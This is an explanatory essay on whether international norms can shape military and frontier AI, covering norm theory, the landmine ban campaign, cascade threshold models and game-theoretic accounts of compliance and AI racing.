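# Can international norms shape the development and use of advanced AI?

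## What is an international norm, and how does it differ from a treaty?

An international norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. Two examples are that armies should spare medical staff in war and that states should give up anti-personnel landmines, though the second is newer and has fewer adherents. Some norms are set out in a treaty, a written agreement that is binding in international law on the states that consent to it. Others appear only in a political declaration or are unwritten. Governments have also begun to propose norms for artificial intelligence (AI). Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI alone, but beyond respect for existing law, they found little agreement that could guide what states do.

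"Advanced AI" covers four kinds of system here. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) uses the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that can "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A decision-support system sorts information for commanders, and some of these systems recommend targets for a person to approve. AI in nuclear command means software that helps detect an attack, carry orders or advise on a launch. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build most of these models, which are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The categories overlap, since an army can build a decision-support system on a frontier model.

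### A standard of appropriate behaviour

Most political scientists define a norm much as *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) does, as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". That identity could be that of a state, a nuclear power or a party to a war. The word "appropriate" separates norms from other regularities in behavior. States do many things alike out of habit or self-interest, and nobody thinks worse of a state that stops. Norms have what Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness", meaning that other members of the community judge the conduct and respond to a breach with disapproval or stigma.

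Leaving nuclear launch decisions to humans is a norm if governments believe that handing them to a computer would be wrong, and would think less of a state that did so. If every nuclear power left these decisions to humans only because no government yet trusted a computer with them, that would be a common practice, and it could end once the software seemed good enough.

The word "norm" does not imply approval. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery and imperialism also rested on norms, which their supporters thought good and which others accepted as obvious or had no power to refuse. Norms differ in strength and reach. A norm may hold only within one region, or it may have wide but weak support.

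Scholars commonly distinguish norms that regulate behaviour from constitutive norms, which create roles or categories. The protection of medics involves both. Before anyone could forbid attacks on medics, states had to accept that an army doctor was a neutral and a non-combatant. Until then, commanders had treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. The argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon is also constitutive. Bode notes that some ship-mounted air defence guns of the late 1970s already had fully automatic tracking and targeting. How states define the term will therefore also determine whether a future prohibition would cover weapons that navies have owned for decades.

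### How to tell that a norm exists

It is circular to infer a norm from states' compliance and then use the norm to explain that compliance. Finnemore and Sikkink avoid this by using what officials say, rather than how states behave, as evidence that a norm exists. They look at how officials justify an act, what they deny having done and what they condemn in others.

Their example is the United States, which refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, a treaty against anti-personnel mines that a large group of states adopted in 1997. President Clinton nevertheless began his *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997) by affirming the goal of eliminating the mines and recalling that they killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year. American negotiators had asked for nine years to phase the mines out and an exception for the demilitarised zone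 between the two Koreas, as Garamone (1997) reported for the US military's news service. RFE/RL's *Clinton Explains Land Mine Decision* (1997) reports that Clinton justified the exception by pointing to the more than one million North Korean troops on the other side of the line. A South Korean official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* argued that the mines deterred the North and so could "greatly reduce human casualties".

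Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that without the norm nobody would have needed to mention or justify the mines in Korea. That inference is a little hasty on its own, since governments explain many military decisions to voters and allies. The kind of explanation makes the case persuasive. Clinton asked for an exception, which concedes the rule, rather than defending landmines as an ordinary weapon. The South Korean official defended the mines in the humanitarian terms that the campaigners had chosen.

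Denials work in a similar way, and Bode describes one involving AI. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used a small attack drone, the Kargu-2, to strike militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, though it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Whatever happened in Libya, STM evidently came to see autonomy as something to disown. Because STM is a company, not a state, the episode is only indirect evidence of what governments think.

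The method has limits. Some governments profess a norm to gain standing or a seat in the discussion without changing their conduct, which Sweijs and Romansky call "norm signalling". Such talk can show that a standard exists, because governments would otherwise gain no credit by professing it, but it is not evidence that the standard restrains anyone. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people take the most deeply rooted norms for granted and do not discuss them, so a lack of debate may mean either that there is no norm or that the norm is very strong. Usually, observers can tell which is true only when someone breaks the supposed norm or proposes to break it.

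### Obligation, precision and delegation

Writers on military AI use the word "norm" in two ways. Sweijs and Romansky mostly contrast norms with law, treating them as flexible, non-binding counterparts to treaties. Bode includes both legal norms and unwritten social ones. The wider usage is more helpful because the same standard can have both legal and non-legal support, and norms differ in how much legal support they have. For example, Bode describes human control over the use of force as a soft commitment in recent declarations that also has an implicit basis in existing law on accountability.

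*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides that question into three parts. *Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds states, so that international law governs the consequences of a breach. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rule defines the required conduct. *Delegation* is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule. Each can vary independently of the others.

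A treaty need not be precise or give anyone the authority to judge compliance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, a duty so general that it is hard to tell when a state has breached it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority to anyone. Each party may also withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and negotiators have copied that clause into most later arms control agreements.

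Obligation adds a set of procedures and a way of arguing. Once a rule is law, an injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and, within limits, retaliate. The accused state must answer in terms of the rule's text, purpose and exceptions, and can no longer simply plead its interests. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that this makes states behave better. They deliberately leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can test whether law improves it, and they say that the practical difference between binding and non-binding texts needs more research. Their only evidence, which is indirect, is that governments take great care over which kind they sign. This suggests that governments, at least, believe the difference matters.

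**Soft law** means written commitments that states adopt without making them legally binding, though the wording may be identical to a treaty's. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, remarked that scholars had used the term for years without agreeing on its meaning. Abbott and colleagues use "soft" more broadly, for any arrangement that is weak on one of their three dimensions, including vague treaties. The standard example in the narrower sense is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a moderately precise East–West accord on security and cooperation that its signatories expressly chose not to make legally binding.

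Wording alone therefore does not always show whether a text is legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, is now working on this problem. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional conclusions of the Commission's drafting committee, which make the common intention of the participants decisive. A clause declaring the text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, but other provisions may contradict it. The title is not decisive either, since a "memorandum of understanding" can be binding.

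**Customary international law** binds states without a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) requires a general practice that states accept as law. This acceptance is similar to "oughtness", and the Commission expressly distinguishes it from "mere usage or habit". The practice has no minimum duration and can include statements and even inaction. A resolution of an international conference cannot create custom by itself, but it can serve as evidence or help a rule to develop. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it. Only the practice of states, and in some cases of international organisations, helps to form custom, so the voluntary commitments of AI companies cannot become customary law, however widespread they are.

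### One rule in four forms

The rule that a human decides on nuclear launch can take any of these forms, and the sentence itself need not change.

| Form | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | After a breach, other states can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten norm | None in law | Low | None | Disapprove and demand an explanation |
| Declaration (soft law) | None in law | As high as the drafters wish | Usually little | Quote the state's own words and apply political pressure |
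| Customary law | Binding, except on persistent objectors | Often low | None, unless states accept a court | Make legal claims |
| Treaty | Binding on the parties, often with a right to withdraw | Low to high | Little in most arms control | Make legal claims and use the treaty's own procedures |

As an unwritten norm, the rule doesn't define "decide", so it is unclear whether an officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation counts as deciding. Governments can settle this in a written declaration, and some nuclear powers have made pledges of this general kind. But a state that later broke its pledge would be accountable politically but not legally.

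Custom would be the hardest form to establish. Few states have nuclear weapons, and they keep their launch procedures secret. Even uniform practice would not be enough, because a government may keep a person in charge out of prudence rather than because it believes the law requires it. A government's statement would help show that belief only if it explicitly described keeping a person in charge as a legal duty, rather than as good policy.

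The parties to a treaty could define "decides", list the systems the rule covers and set up a body to hear disputes. They would probably not set up that body, judging by the US–Soviet arms control treaties. Abbott and colleagues class those treaties as high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, which left the two governments to interpret the rules themselves. A treaty also would not by itself let anyone see inside another state's command system.

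### Which stage a norm covers

States can attach separate norms to the development, testing, possession, transfer and use of the same technology. The Ottawa Convention on landmines covers most of these activities; the Stimson Center's *US Announces Important New Landmines Policy* lists use, stockpiling, production and transfer. The 1963 test ban restricted only testing, so states could keep their existing nuclear weapons.

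A state can also accept a norm at one stage, such as production, and hold back at another, such as use, so asking whether it "accepted the norm" can be too coarse. By 2014 the United States was still outside the landmine treaty but had promised not to produce or acquire any more mines that violated it. The White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2014) made a more limited commitment on use and possession. The United States would not use the mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and it would destroy stockpiles not required for the defence of South Korea.

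The same goes for AI. Sweijs and Romansky argue that regulation has to cover the whole chain from production and proliferation to deployment and employment, and the launch rule shows why one might want this. Because it is a norm on use, a government could follow it fully while building an automated launch system, testing it and keeping it ready. The earliest stages matter even more for frontier AI, since a norm on military use doesn't restrict which models companies train or how they test them.

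### What three schools expect

Theorists of international relations agree that states often follow norms but disagree about why. Compliance that requires no sacrifice is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. The informative cases are those in which a state made a large sacrifice to comply, or could have broken the norm without being detected.

**Realists** think states act mainly on power and material interest. In this view, strong states promote the norms that suit them, weaker states go along, and a norm lasts until it blocks something a powerful state badly wants. A realist would expect the launch rule to hold as long as automation offers no military advantage, and would not rely on it after that. Realism was not always so dismissive of norms. Finnemore and Sikkink note that Hans Morgenthau, one of its founders, wrote at length about how morality and law limit the exercise of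 power. They date the narrower version of realism to the 1970s, when realists borrowed the methods of economics.

**Institutionalists**, whom Finnemore and Sikkink discuss as liberals, start with the same self-interested states but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They reason from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In the Stag Hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. Norms help by defining what counts as cooperation and giving each side some reason to expect it. If all nuclear powers fear an accidental launch more than they value a faster one, the launch rule resembles a Stag Hunt, and the main obstacle is doubt about whether the others will comply. Institutionalists would therefore expect clear rules and good information to make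 a large difference.

**Constructivists** hold that shared ideas shape what states want, so a norm can stop states from considering an option, as well as make it less attractive. On this view, the launch rule would be most secure once officers no longer thought of automation as an option. Finnemore and Sikkink, themselves constructivists, admit that the school has explained stability better than change, and they developed their account of how norms emerge and spread to address that weakness. They also reject the usual contrast between norms and calculation. People who promote a norm often calculate how to change what others value, and a government may endorse a rule for tactical reasons long before its officials believe in it.

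## How does a norm spread from a few advocates to most states?

The best-known answer is Finnemore and Sikkink's norm "life cycle", which they based mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war. In the first stage, advocates persuade a few governments to accept a new standard. Many proposed norms never get past this stage. If enough governments accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a "norm cascade" begins, in which other states adopt it quickly, largely under pressure from those that already have. In the last stage, internalisation, states build the norm into law, training and routine, and officials stop debating it.

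The stages differ in who pushes for the norm and why states accept it, and women's suffrage shows this most clearly. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. American campaigners demanded the vote for women at the Seneca Falls convention in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states had granted it. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The faster pace is not conclusive, since some of the later adopters were new states writing their first constitutions. The change in causes is better evidence. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so without such pressure.

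### Emergence

A norm entrepreneur is a person, organisation or state that promotes a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink trace the norm of protecting wounded soldiers and medical staff to one such person, Henry Dunant of Geneva, who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. They find it hard to explain why people like Dunant act without referring to empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. Self-interest still matters, however. The Red Cross had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning.

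At this stage advocates rely mainly on persuasion, and much of that involves choosing what to call a practice. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress under that name, because many societies value male circumcision. They gained support after renaming the practice "female genital mutilation" and campaigning against it as violence against women. Sometimes advocates deliberately break existing standards, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes.

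Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and their choice affects which norms succeed. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs partly because they could not quantify the benefits. An international organisation may have money and leverage over weak states, whereas a network of campaigners can usually only try to persuade a powerful state. In most cases advocates also need to get the norm into a treaty or an organisation's rules before it can spread widely, because written rules define what counts as a breach. Suffrage was an exception because it spread widely before any global body had adopted it.

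### Tipping points and critical states

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that norms rarely tip before about one-third of all states have adopted them. One-third was roughly twenty states in 1930 and roughly sixty in May 1997, when sixty states supported a landmine ban. Finnemore and Sikkink call this hypothesis tentative and concede that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. A tipping point is also easier to identify after a norm has spread than while it is still spreading. The estimate is best treated as a rough minimum, since it does not imply that a norm adopted by a third of states will spread further.

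The hypothesis depends on which states adopt the norm as well as how many. A critical state is one whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose, such as a major producer of the weapon in question. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Which states adopt a norm matters greatly for AI, because a third of the world's governments could endorse a norm on training frontier models without including any state where companies train them.

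The idea of critical states is hard to test. The United States, Russia and China all had large stocks of landmines and so look critical by the first criterion, yet the ban spread without them. Finnemore and Sikkink reasonably reply that a cascade needs only some of the critical states, but they do not say how many, so an observer can identify the necessary ones only after the norm has spread.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

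In a threshold model, small differences among states can decide whether a norm spreads. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the classic version in 1978. Each state has a threshold, the number of other states that must adopt the norm before it does. If *n* states have adopted, the number of adopters in the next round is *F*(*n*), the number of states whose threshold is *n* or lower. Adoption stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*.

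Suppose that each of ten states will adopt a norm once a certain number of others have, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state at 0 adopts unprompted, which is enough for the state at 1, and those two are enough for the state at 2. All ten adopt in turn. If the second state's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first state would still adopt, but no other state would follow, because each would need at least two earlier adoptions. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

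| Thresholds of the ten states | Adopters after each round | Final number |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, and seven states at 3 | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, and seven states at 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3 |

Someone who saw only the results of the first two rows would probably conclude that one group of states favoured the norm and the other rejected it, when the groups are nearly identical. The comparison also suggests that advocates should focus on states that are nearly ready to join. In the second group, moving either of the states at 2 down to 1 brings in all ten, while moving the most reluctant state from 9 to 8 achieves nothing. A critical state can have a similar effect. If the other states counted the second group's first adopter as two states, both states at 2 would join and the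 others would follow.

The third row comes closest to Finnemore and Sikkink's pattern of slow growth to about a third of states, then rapid adoption. The rapid adoption happens only because seven states share a threshold of 3. If they shared a threshold of 4, adoption would stop at three states. The model is therefore no basis for expecting a tipping point at a third rather than at a fifth or a half, and no one can observe a government's threshold before it acts. Thresholds are also fixed in the model, although norm entrepreneurs spend most of their time trying to lower them.

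### Cascade and internalisation

After the tipping point, governments that have adopted the norm press others to do the same through praise and criticism, sometimes backed by aid or sanctions. Campaigners and international organisations monitor who has complied. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialisation rather than "contagion" because it is deliberate. They suggest three reasons why governments give in. Governments want legitimacy abroad, partly because citizens judge their own rulers by what other countries say about them. They want to show that they belong to a group, such as liberal or European states. Leaders also want to be respected by others and to think well of themselves.

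The evidence for the last two motives comes mainly from experiments on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that such findings are difficult to extend to states. But their account yields the testable prediction that governments unsure of their standing will adopt new norms most eagerly. They cite Amy Gurowitz, who found Japan more open than Germany to international norms on refugees and attributed this to Japan's insecurity about its role as a political leader.

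Professions and bureaucracies are the main actors in the third stage. Military academies, law schools and medical schools teach values as well as skills, and graduates carry those values into government. Repetition also helps, because officials who follow a procedure for years tend to stop questioning it. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers.

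States can adopt a rule without ever following it routinely, or stop following it while it remains formally in force. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, give the example of declarations of war. The Hague Convention of 1907 called for them, and states have largely stopped making them since the Second World War, but nobody has changed the formal rules. Bernstein and colleagues object that Finnemore and Sikkink followed only norms through the life cycle, despite recognising that institutions consist of both norms and practices. The objection is fair, and it affects the third stage most, because counting signatures cannot show whether officers and officials have changed what they do. Norms may also arise from practice, without an entrepreneur.

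### The campaign against landmines

The ban on anti-personnel mines went from a campaigners' demand to a treaty in force within seven years. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on Richard Price's account of it, *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). In 1992 six non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Some of them fitted artificial limbs or cleared mines, so they could document the damage from first-hand experience.

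International law already restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them. The campaigners built on its prohibition of attacks on civilians. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, and may kill decades after a war ends, so they argued that anyone who accepted the immunity of civilians should reject the weapon itself. Price calls this technique grafting, or attaching a new norm to an established one. He had described something similar in the history of chemical weapons, whose opponents drew on an older prohibition of poison.

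Grafting still leaves room for argument. Armies could reply that mapped and fenced minefields spare civilians, so the old rule called for more careful use, not a ban. The campaigners answered with photographs of the injured and evidence that armies in many wars had neither mapped nor fenced their mines. They also pressed governments to show that mines were useful enough to justify the harm they caused. In 1996 the Red Cross questioned how much military difference mines had made, in a review of past conflicts endorsed by serving and retired officers.

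Negotiations on mines, like the later campaign against autonomous weapons, began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. At meetings in Vienna in 1995 and Geneva in 1996, the parties tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them, because any party that wanted to keep the weapon could block a ban. Canada then took the matter outside the CCW. In October 1996 it hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet drafted. Negotiators completed the text in Oslo in under three weeks in September 1997. Their rules allowed decisions by vote, so a single objector could not block the treaty, and they rejected the exceptions that the United States had requested.

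Fifty governments backed the goal of banning anti-personnel landmines at the Ottawa meeting of October 1996. Sixty did by May 1997, and 122 states signed the treaty that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" it that month, but most signatories ratified later.) The treaty needed forty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999.

Support doubled in the seven months after May 1997, which fits a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that Britain and France, both producers of mines, may have helped to set off the increase when they decided to support the treaty in mid-1997. But both countries had just elected new governments, so domestic politics could explain their decisions at least as well as pressure from other states could. That explanation would fit the model less well, because the model gives domestic politics less weight after the tipping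 point.

*Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) compares the landmine treaty with the 2008 convention on cluster munitions and argues that both cascades began earlier than the life cycle implies, and for different reasons. In Petrova's account, early adopters wanted to lead rather than copy their peers, and campaigners won them over more with praise than with shaming. She also argues that opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped these norms spread. A plausible reason is that a middle-sized state gains more distinction by leading on a norm the great powers reject than by signing one they already support. If Petrova is right, support for a norm can grow rapidly before a third of all states have joined, although a wish to lead cannot explain why later states joined.

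The states that stayed out of the treaty acted only partly in line with the norm. The United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the campaign had much support among governments and long before the country made pledges on production and use. Russia and China announced narrower export restrictions in the mid-1990s. But all three kept large stockpiles, and Russian forces laid mines in Chechnya. The norm seems to have affected these states most where complying required little sacrifice. Several European states on or near Russia's border joined the treaty but have since withdrawn.

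### Local versions

The life cycle describes adoption as a yes-or-no decision about a fixed standard. Acharya argues in *How Ideas Spread* that most disputes over foreign norms end somewhere between acceptance and rejection. He calls the usual result localisation, in which local actors select parts of an outside norm and rebuild them to fit their existing beliefs and institutions. This can involve grafting and framing, which outsiders often do, but in localisation the recipients take the initiative. Acharya takes the idea from historians of early Southeast Asia, who found that rulers there borrowed Indian ideas of kingship to strengthen their own authority and left out what might have undermined it.

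Acharya tests it on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which received two proposals in the 1990s. The first called for regular security talks among all the states of the region. It derived from "common security", a European Cold War idea that advocates in Asia had reworked as "cooperative security". After some argument, ASEAN accepted it, opened security dialogues among its own members and became the centre of a new forum for the wider Asia-Pacific. The second proposal, "flexible engagement", grew out of ideas about humanitarian intervention and would have had members go beyond their long-standing rule against interfering in each other's internal affairs. It failed, leaving only some weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that members could fit the first proposal to their existing norms and use it to raise ASEAN's standing, while the second threatened a norm they valued.

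Finnemore and Sikkink anticipated part of this when they wrote that domestic norms filter international ones and that a new norm always has to compete with older ones. Localisation therefore corrects their life-cycle model more than it refutes it. But if governments adopt different versions of a standard, counting adopters overstates how much they agree. Different versions are especially likely when a norm is loosely worded, such as one that requires "human control" over weapons without defining it.

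### Opponents and continuing disputes

Some states that have not adopted a norm are organised opponents, although the life cycle treats them mostly as followers who have yet to be persuaded. The political scientist Alan Bloomfield calls actors who defend the existing order against a proposed norm "antipreneurs". He argues that they usually have the easier task, because they only have to prevent agreement, while entrepreneurs have to build it. Antipreneurs can delay, cast doubt on the evidence and, in a consensus forum, use a veto. The landmine campaign indirectly supports his point, because the campaigners won only after Canada had moved the talks to a forum where opponents had no veto. The largest military powers were absent as a result.

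Antje Wiener, a leading theorist of contestation, objects that states and citizens go on disputing what a norm means and where it applies after it has been adopted, and that people in different places read the same words differently. These continuing disputes are hard to reconcile with a final stage in which debate dies out. They can also strengthen a norm, because people who have had a chance to challenge a rule are more likely to regard it as legitimate.

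A defender of the life cycle can reply that some of these disputes are compatible with internalisation. A government that asks whether an army ambulance carrying ammunition keeps its protection still accepts that medics must not be attacked, whereas a government that claims a right to shoot medics does not. But the life cycle has no stage for a norm that weakens, and Finnemore and Sikkink say only that completing the cycle is not inevitable and that new norms may later compete with established ones.

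### The norms that failed

Critics also charge that scholars have built their theories mostly on norms that succeeded. Acharya repeats Jeffrey Checkel's complaint that they neglect "the dog who didn't bark". Successful campaigns tend to have committed leaders, vivid images and links to older norms, but unsuccessful campaigns may have had them too. Without studying the failures, nobody can tell which features caused the successes. Causes are even harder to identify if the threshold model is right, because two nearly identical groups of states can then end up at opposite extremes.

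Finnemore and Sikkink do discuss one failure, the temperance movement. It was powerful and shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached a tipping point. They explain the difference with a hypothesis from Margaret Keck and Sikkink that norms spread best when they demand legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short. The campaign against landmines fits this well. Temperance is a less convincing contrast than it looks, because its supporters also said they were protecting vulnerable people, the wives and children of drunkards. The explanation might still hold if the chain from alcohol to injury was too long, but an analyst who already knows which campaign failed can always judge its chain too long.

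Later research has done more to address this criticism. Acharya's study compares a norm that ASEAN accepted with one that it rejected in the same decade, which rules out many rival explanations. Jennifer Bailey's 2008 study examines the campaign to end commercial whaling as a case of failed norm change. Such studies can show why particular norms stall, but not how often norms succeed, because no one has a list of all the norms that advocates have proposed, and those with the least support are the least likely to have been recorded.

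## Why do states obey norms that no one can enforce?

No world government can make states keep a norm. Mearsheimer (1994) points out in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that states have to choose to obey even the rules they wrote themselves. Other states can still respond to a breach, and many explanations of compliance start with those responses. *Why Comply?*, by Checkel, divides the explanations into two families. Rationalists point to coercion, material incentives and the weighing of gains against losses. Constructivists point to social learning and socialisation, which change what a government wants. Checkel thinks both explain important aspects of compliance, and several mechanisms can act on the same government at once. But the two families predict different behaviour, especially when a breach would stay secret or when other states have begun to cheat.

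### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is restraint by one side that depends on restraint by the other. The standard model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two rivals have agreed not to build a weapon. In each round, a state receives *R* if both comply and *P* if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater receives *T* and the other receives *S*, where *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If the game lasts only one round, both states cheat, because *T* exceeds *R* and *P* exceeds *S*, and each receives *P* instead of *R*.

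Repetition can change this. Let each state value a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a patient government has a high one. Suppose also that a victim discovers cheating after *k* rounds and then cheats forever in return. A state that always complies receives *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheater receives *T* for *k* rounds and *P* from then on, which comes to

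*T*(1 − *dᵏ*)/(1 − *d*) + *dᵏP*/(1 − *d*).

Complying is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *dᵏ*) + *dᵏP*, which rearranges to

*dᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The right-hand side is the cheater's gain in each undetected round divided by the drop in its payoff once the other side retaliates. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, it equals 0.5. States then need a *d* of at least 0.5 to keep the agreement if discovery takes one round, about 0.84 if it takes four, and 0.93 if it takes ten. Two states with a *d* of 0.8 would keep the agreement if each could catch the other within three rounds, but would break it if detection took four.

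Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) derives an equivalent condition in continuous time. His "detection lag" includes the time needed to notice a breach and to respond to it, so a state that sees a breach at once but needs years to respond is no better off than one that finds out late. He also shows that unequal agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. In the example above, lowering one side's *R* from 3 to 2 raises the *d* it needs at *k* = 1 from 0.5 to 0.75.

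Permanent retaliation is a severe assumption, and a single false alarm would end the agreement for good. Under the milder rule of tit-for-tat, each state copies the other's last move, so the two can return to restraint. But this threat deters less. If *S* = 0 and *k* = 1, tit-for-tat requires a *d* of about 0.67. Both rules also depend on states being able to tell cooperation from defection, which Oye (1985) calls recognition in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*.

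If reciprocity sustains a norm, states should invest in monitoring, match each other's conduct and abandon restraint soon after they learn that the other side has done so. They should also be willing to break the norm against an enemy that cannot retaliate in kind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies that agree to slow down. Rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because the company can build a larger lead before its rivals respond.

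### When a cheater keeps its lead

The derivation assumes that retaliation pushes the cheater's payoff back to *P*, so that cheating in secret brings no lasting gain. But the cheater may have built something its rival cannot quickly match, leaving it with a payoff of *W* after discovery. If *W* is below *R*, the condition becomes *dᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *W*), which is harder to meet the larger *W* is.

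| Cheater's payoff after discovery (*W*) | *d* required if discovery takes 1 round | *d* required if it takes 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting lead) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | None is high enough | None is high enough |

If *W* exceeds *R*, the cheater does better than *R* in every round, receiving *T* before discovery and *W* afterwards, so no value of *d* makes restraint the better choice. A patient government is even more tempted to cheat, because it places more value on a lasting lead. Each side can work this out about the other, so both race. If they finish level, both receive *P*, which is worse than the *R* they would have received from restraint.

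Reciprocity is therefore a poor foundation for norms on any technology that governments expect to give a lasting lead. Mearsheimer argues that in military affairs generally, the balance of power can shift so fast that a cheater could inflict a decisive defeat. The underlying problem is that states may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain they both prefer (Fearon 1995).

Faster detection helps here only if it comes early enough to stop the lead from forming, which lowers *W*. Inspectors would therefore have to catch preparations as well as finished weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers compliance checks built into AI hardware, argues that near-real-time checks would leave a cheater perhaps only hours to do something decisive. But according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), growth in computing power shortens the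 time a country has to respond to a rival's secret AI advance, even if the visible gap between the two does not change. An inspection schedule that was adequate when states signed an agreement could therefore become too slow.

The belief that a lead will last can also be wrong. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years. Suppose a government thinks that cheating will bring a lasting lead worth 4 a round with probability *p*, and otherwise ordinary retaliation that leaves it with 1. Its expected payoff after discovery is 1 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 3 it would get from complying only if *p* is above two-thirds. Below that, a sufficiently patient government would still comply, so doubt about whether a lead would last favours restraint.

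Writers on AI disagree about these payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone to make its systems safer loses security, so both countries cut safety work to a minimum. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race endangers the racers too, so mutual restraint is better for a state than racing alone, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the same view and infers that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the costs of winning can be larger or smaller than the benefits. These writers mostly agree on the mathematics and disagree mainly about how dangerous winning would be. A government acts on its own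 estimate of that danger, so one that expects to win safely will still see *W* as greater than *R*.

### Reputation

A state that breaks a norm may also lose the trust of states it never harmed. Finnemore and Sikkink note that being labelled a "rogue state" damages trust and credibility, which states need in order to gain from dealing with one another. In the model, that damage reduces *W*. If a lasting lead is worth 4 a round and restraint is worth 3, then restraint becomes possible again when sanctions and lost agreements reduce the cheater's gain by more than 1 a round. But a state with a large enough lead might no longer need the partners it had offended.

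If states obey norms to protect their reputations, we would expect them to hide or deny breaches, and to comply most carefully when they are being watched and expect to need partners. How much reputation restrains them depends on how widely observers generalise from a breach. If a state breaks a fishing agreement, others may conclude only that it is unreliable on fishing. A government may also want a reputation for toughness, and ignoring a norm is one way to earn it.

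### Coordination on a focal point

Two people who must meet in New York but have not agreed on a place may both think of Grand Central Station. The economist Thomas Schelling made this the standard example of a focal point, a solution that each side expects the other to choose. States that want to limit a conflict but cannot negotiate face a similar problem, and a norm can solve it. Schelling argued that both armies can recognise a limit of "no gas", but with "some gas" they would have to guess how much, where and against whom.

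If a norm works this way, simple prohibitions should last longer than graded ones. Once a state crosses the line, restraint may collapse entirely, because there is no other limit that both sides would think of. States should comply even without monitoring when no state gains by being the only one to depart from the rule. Fearon describes air traffic control guidelines, for example, as largely self-enforcing.

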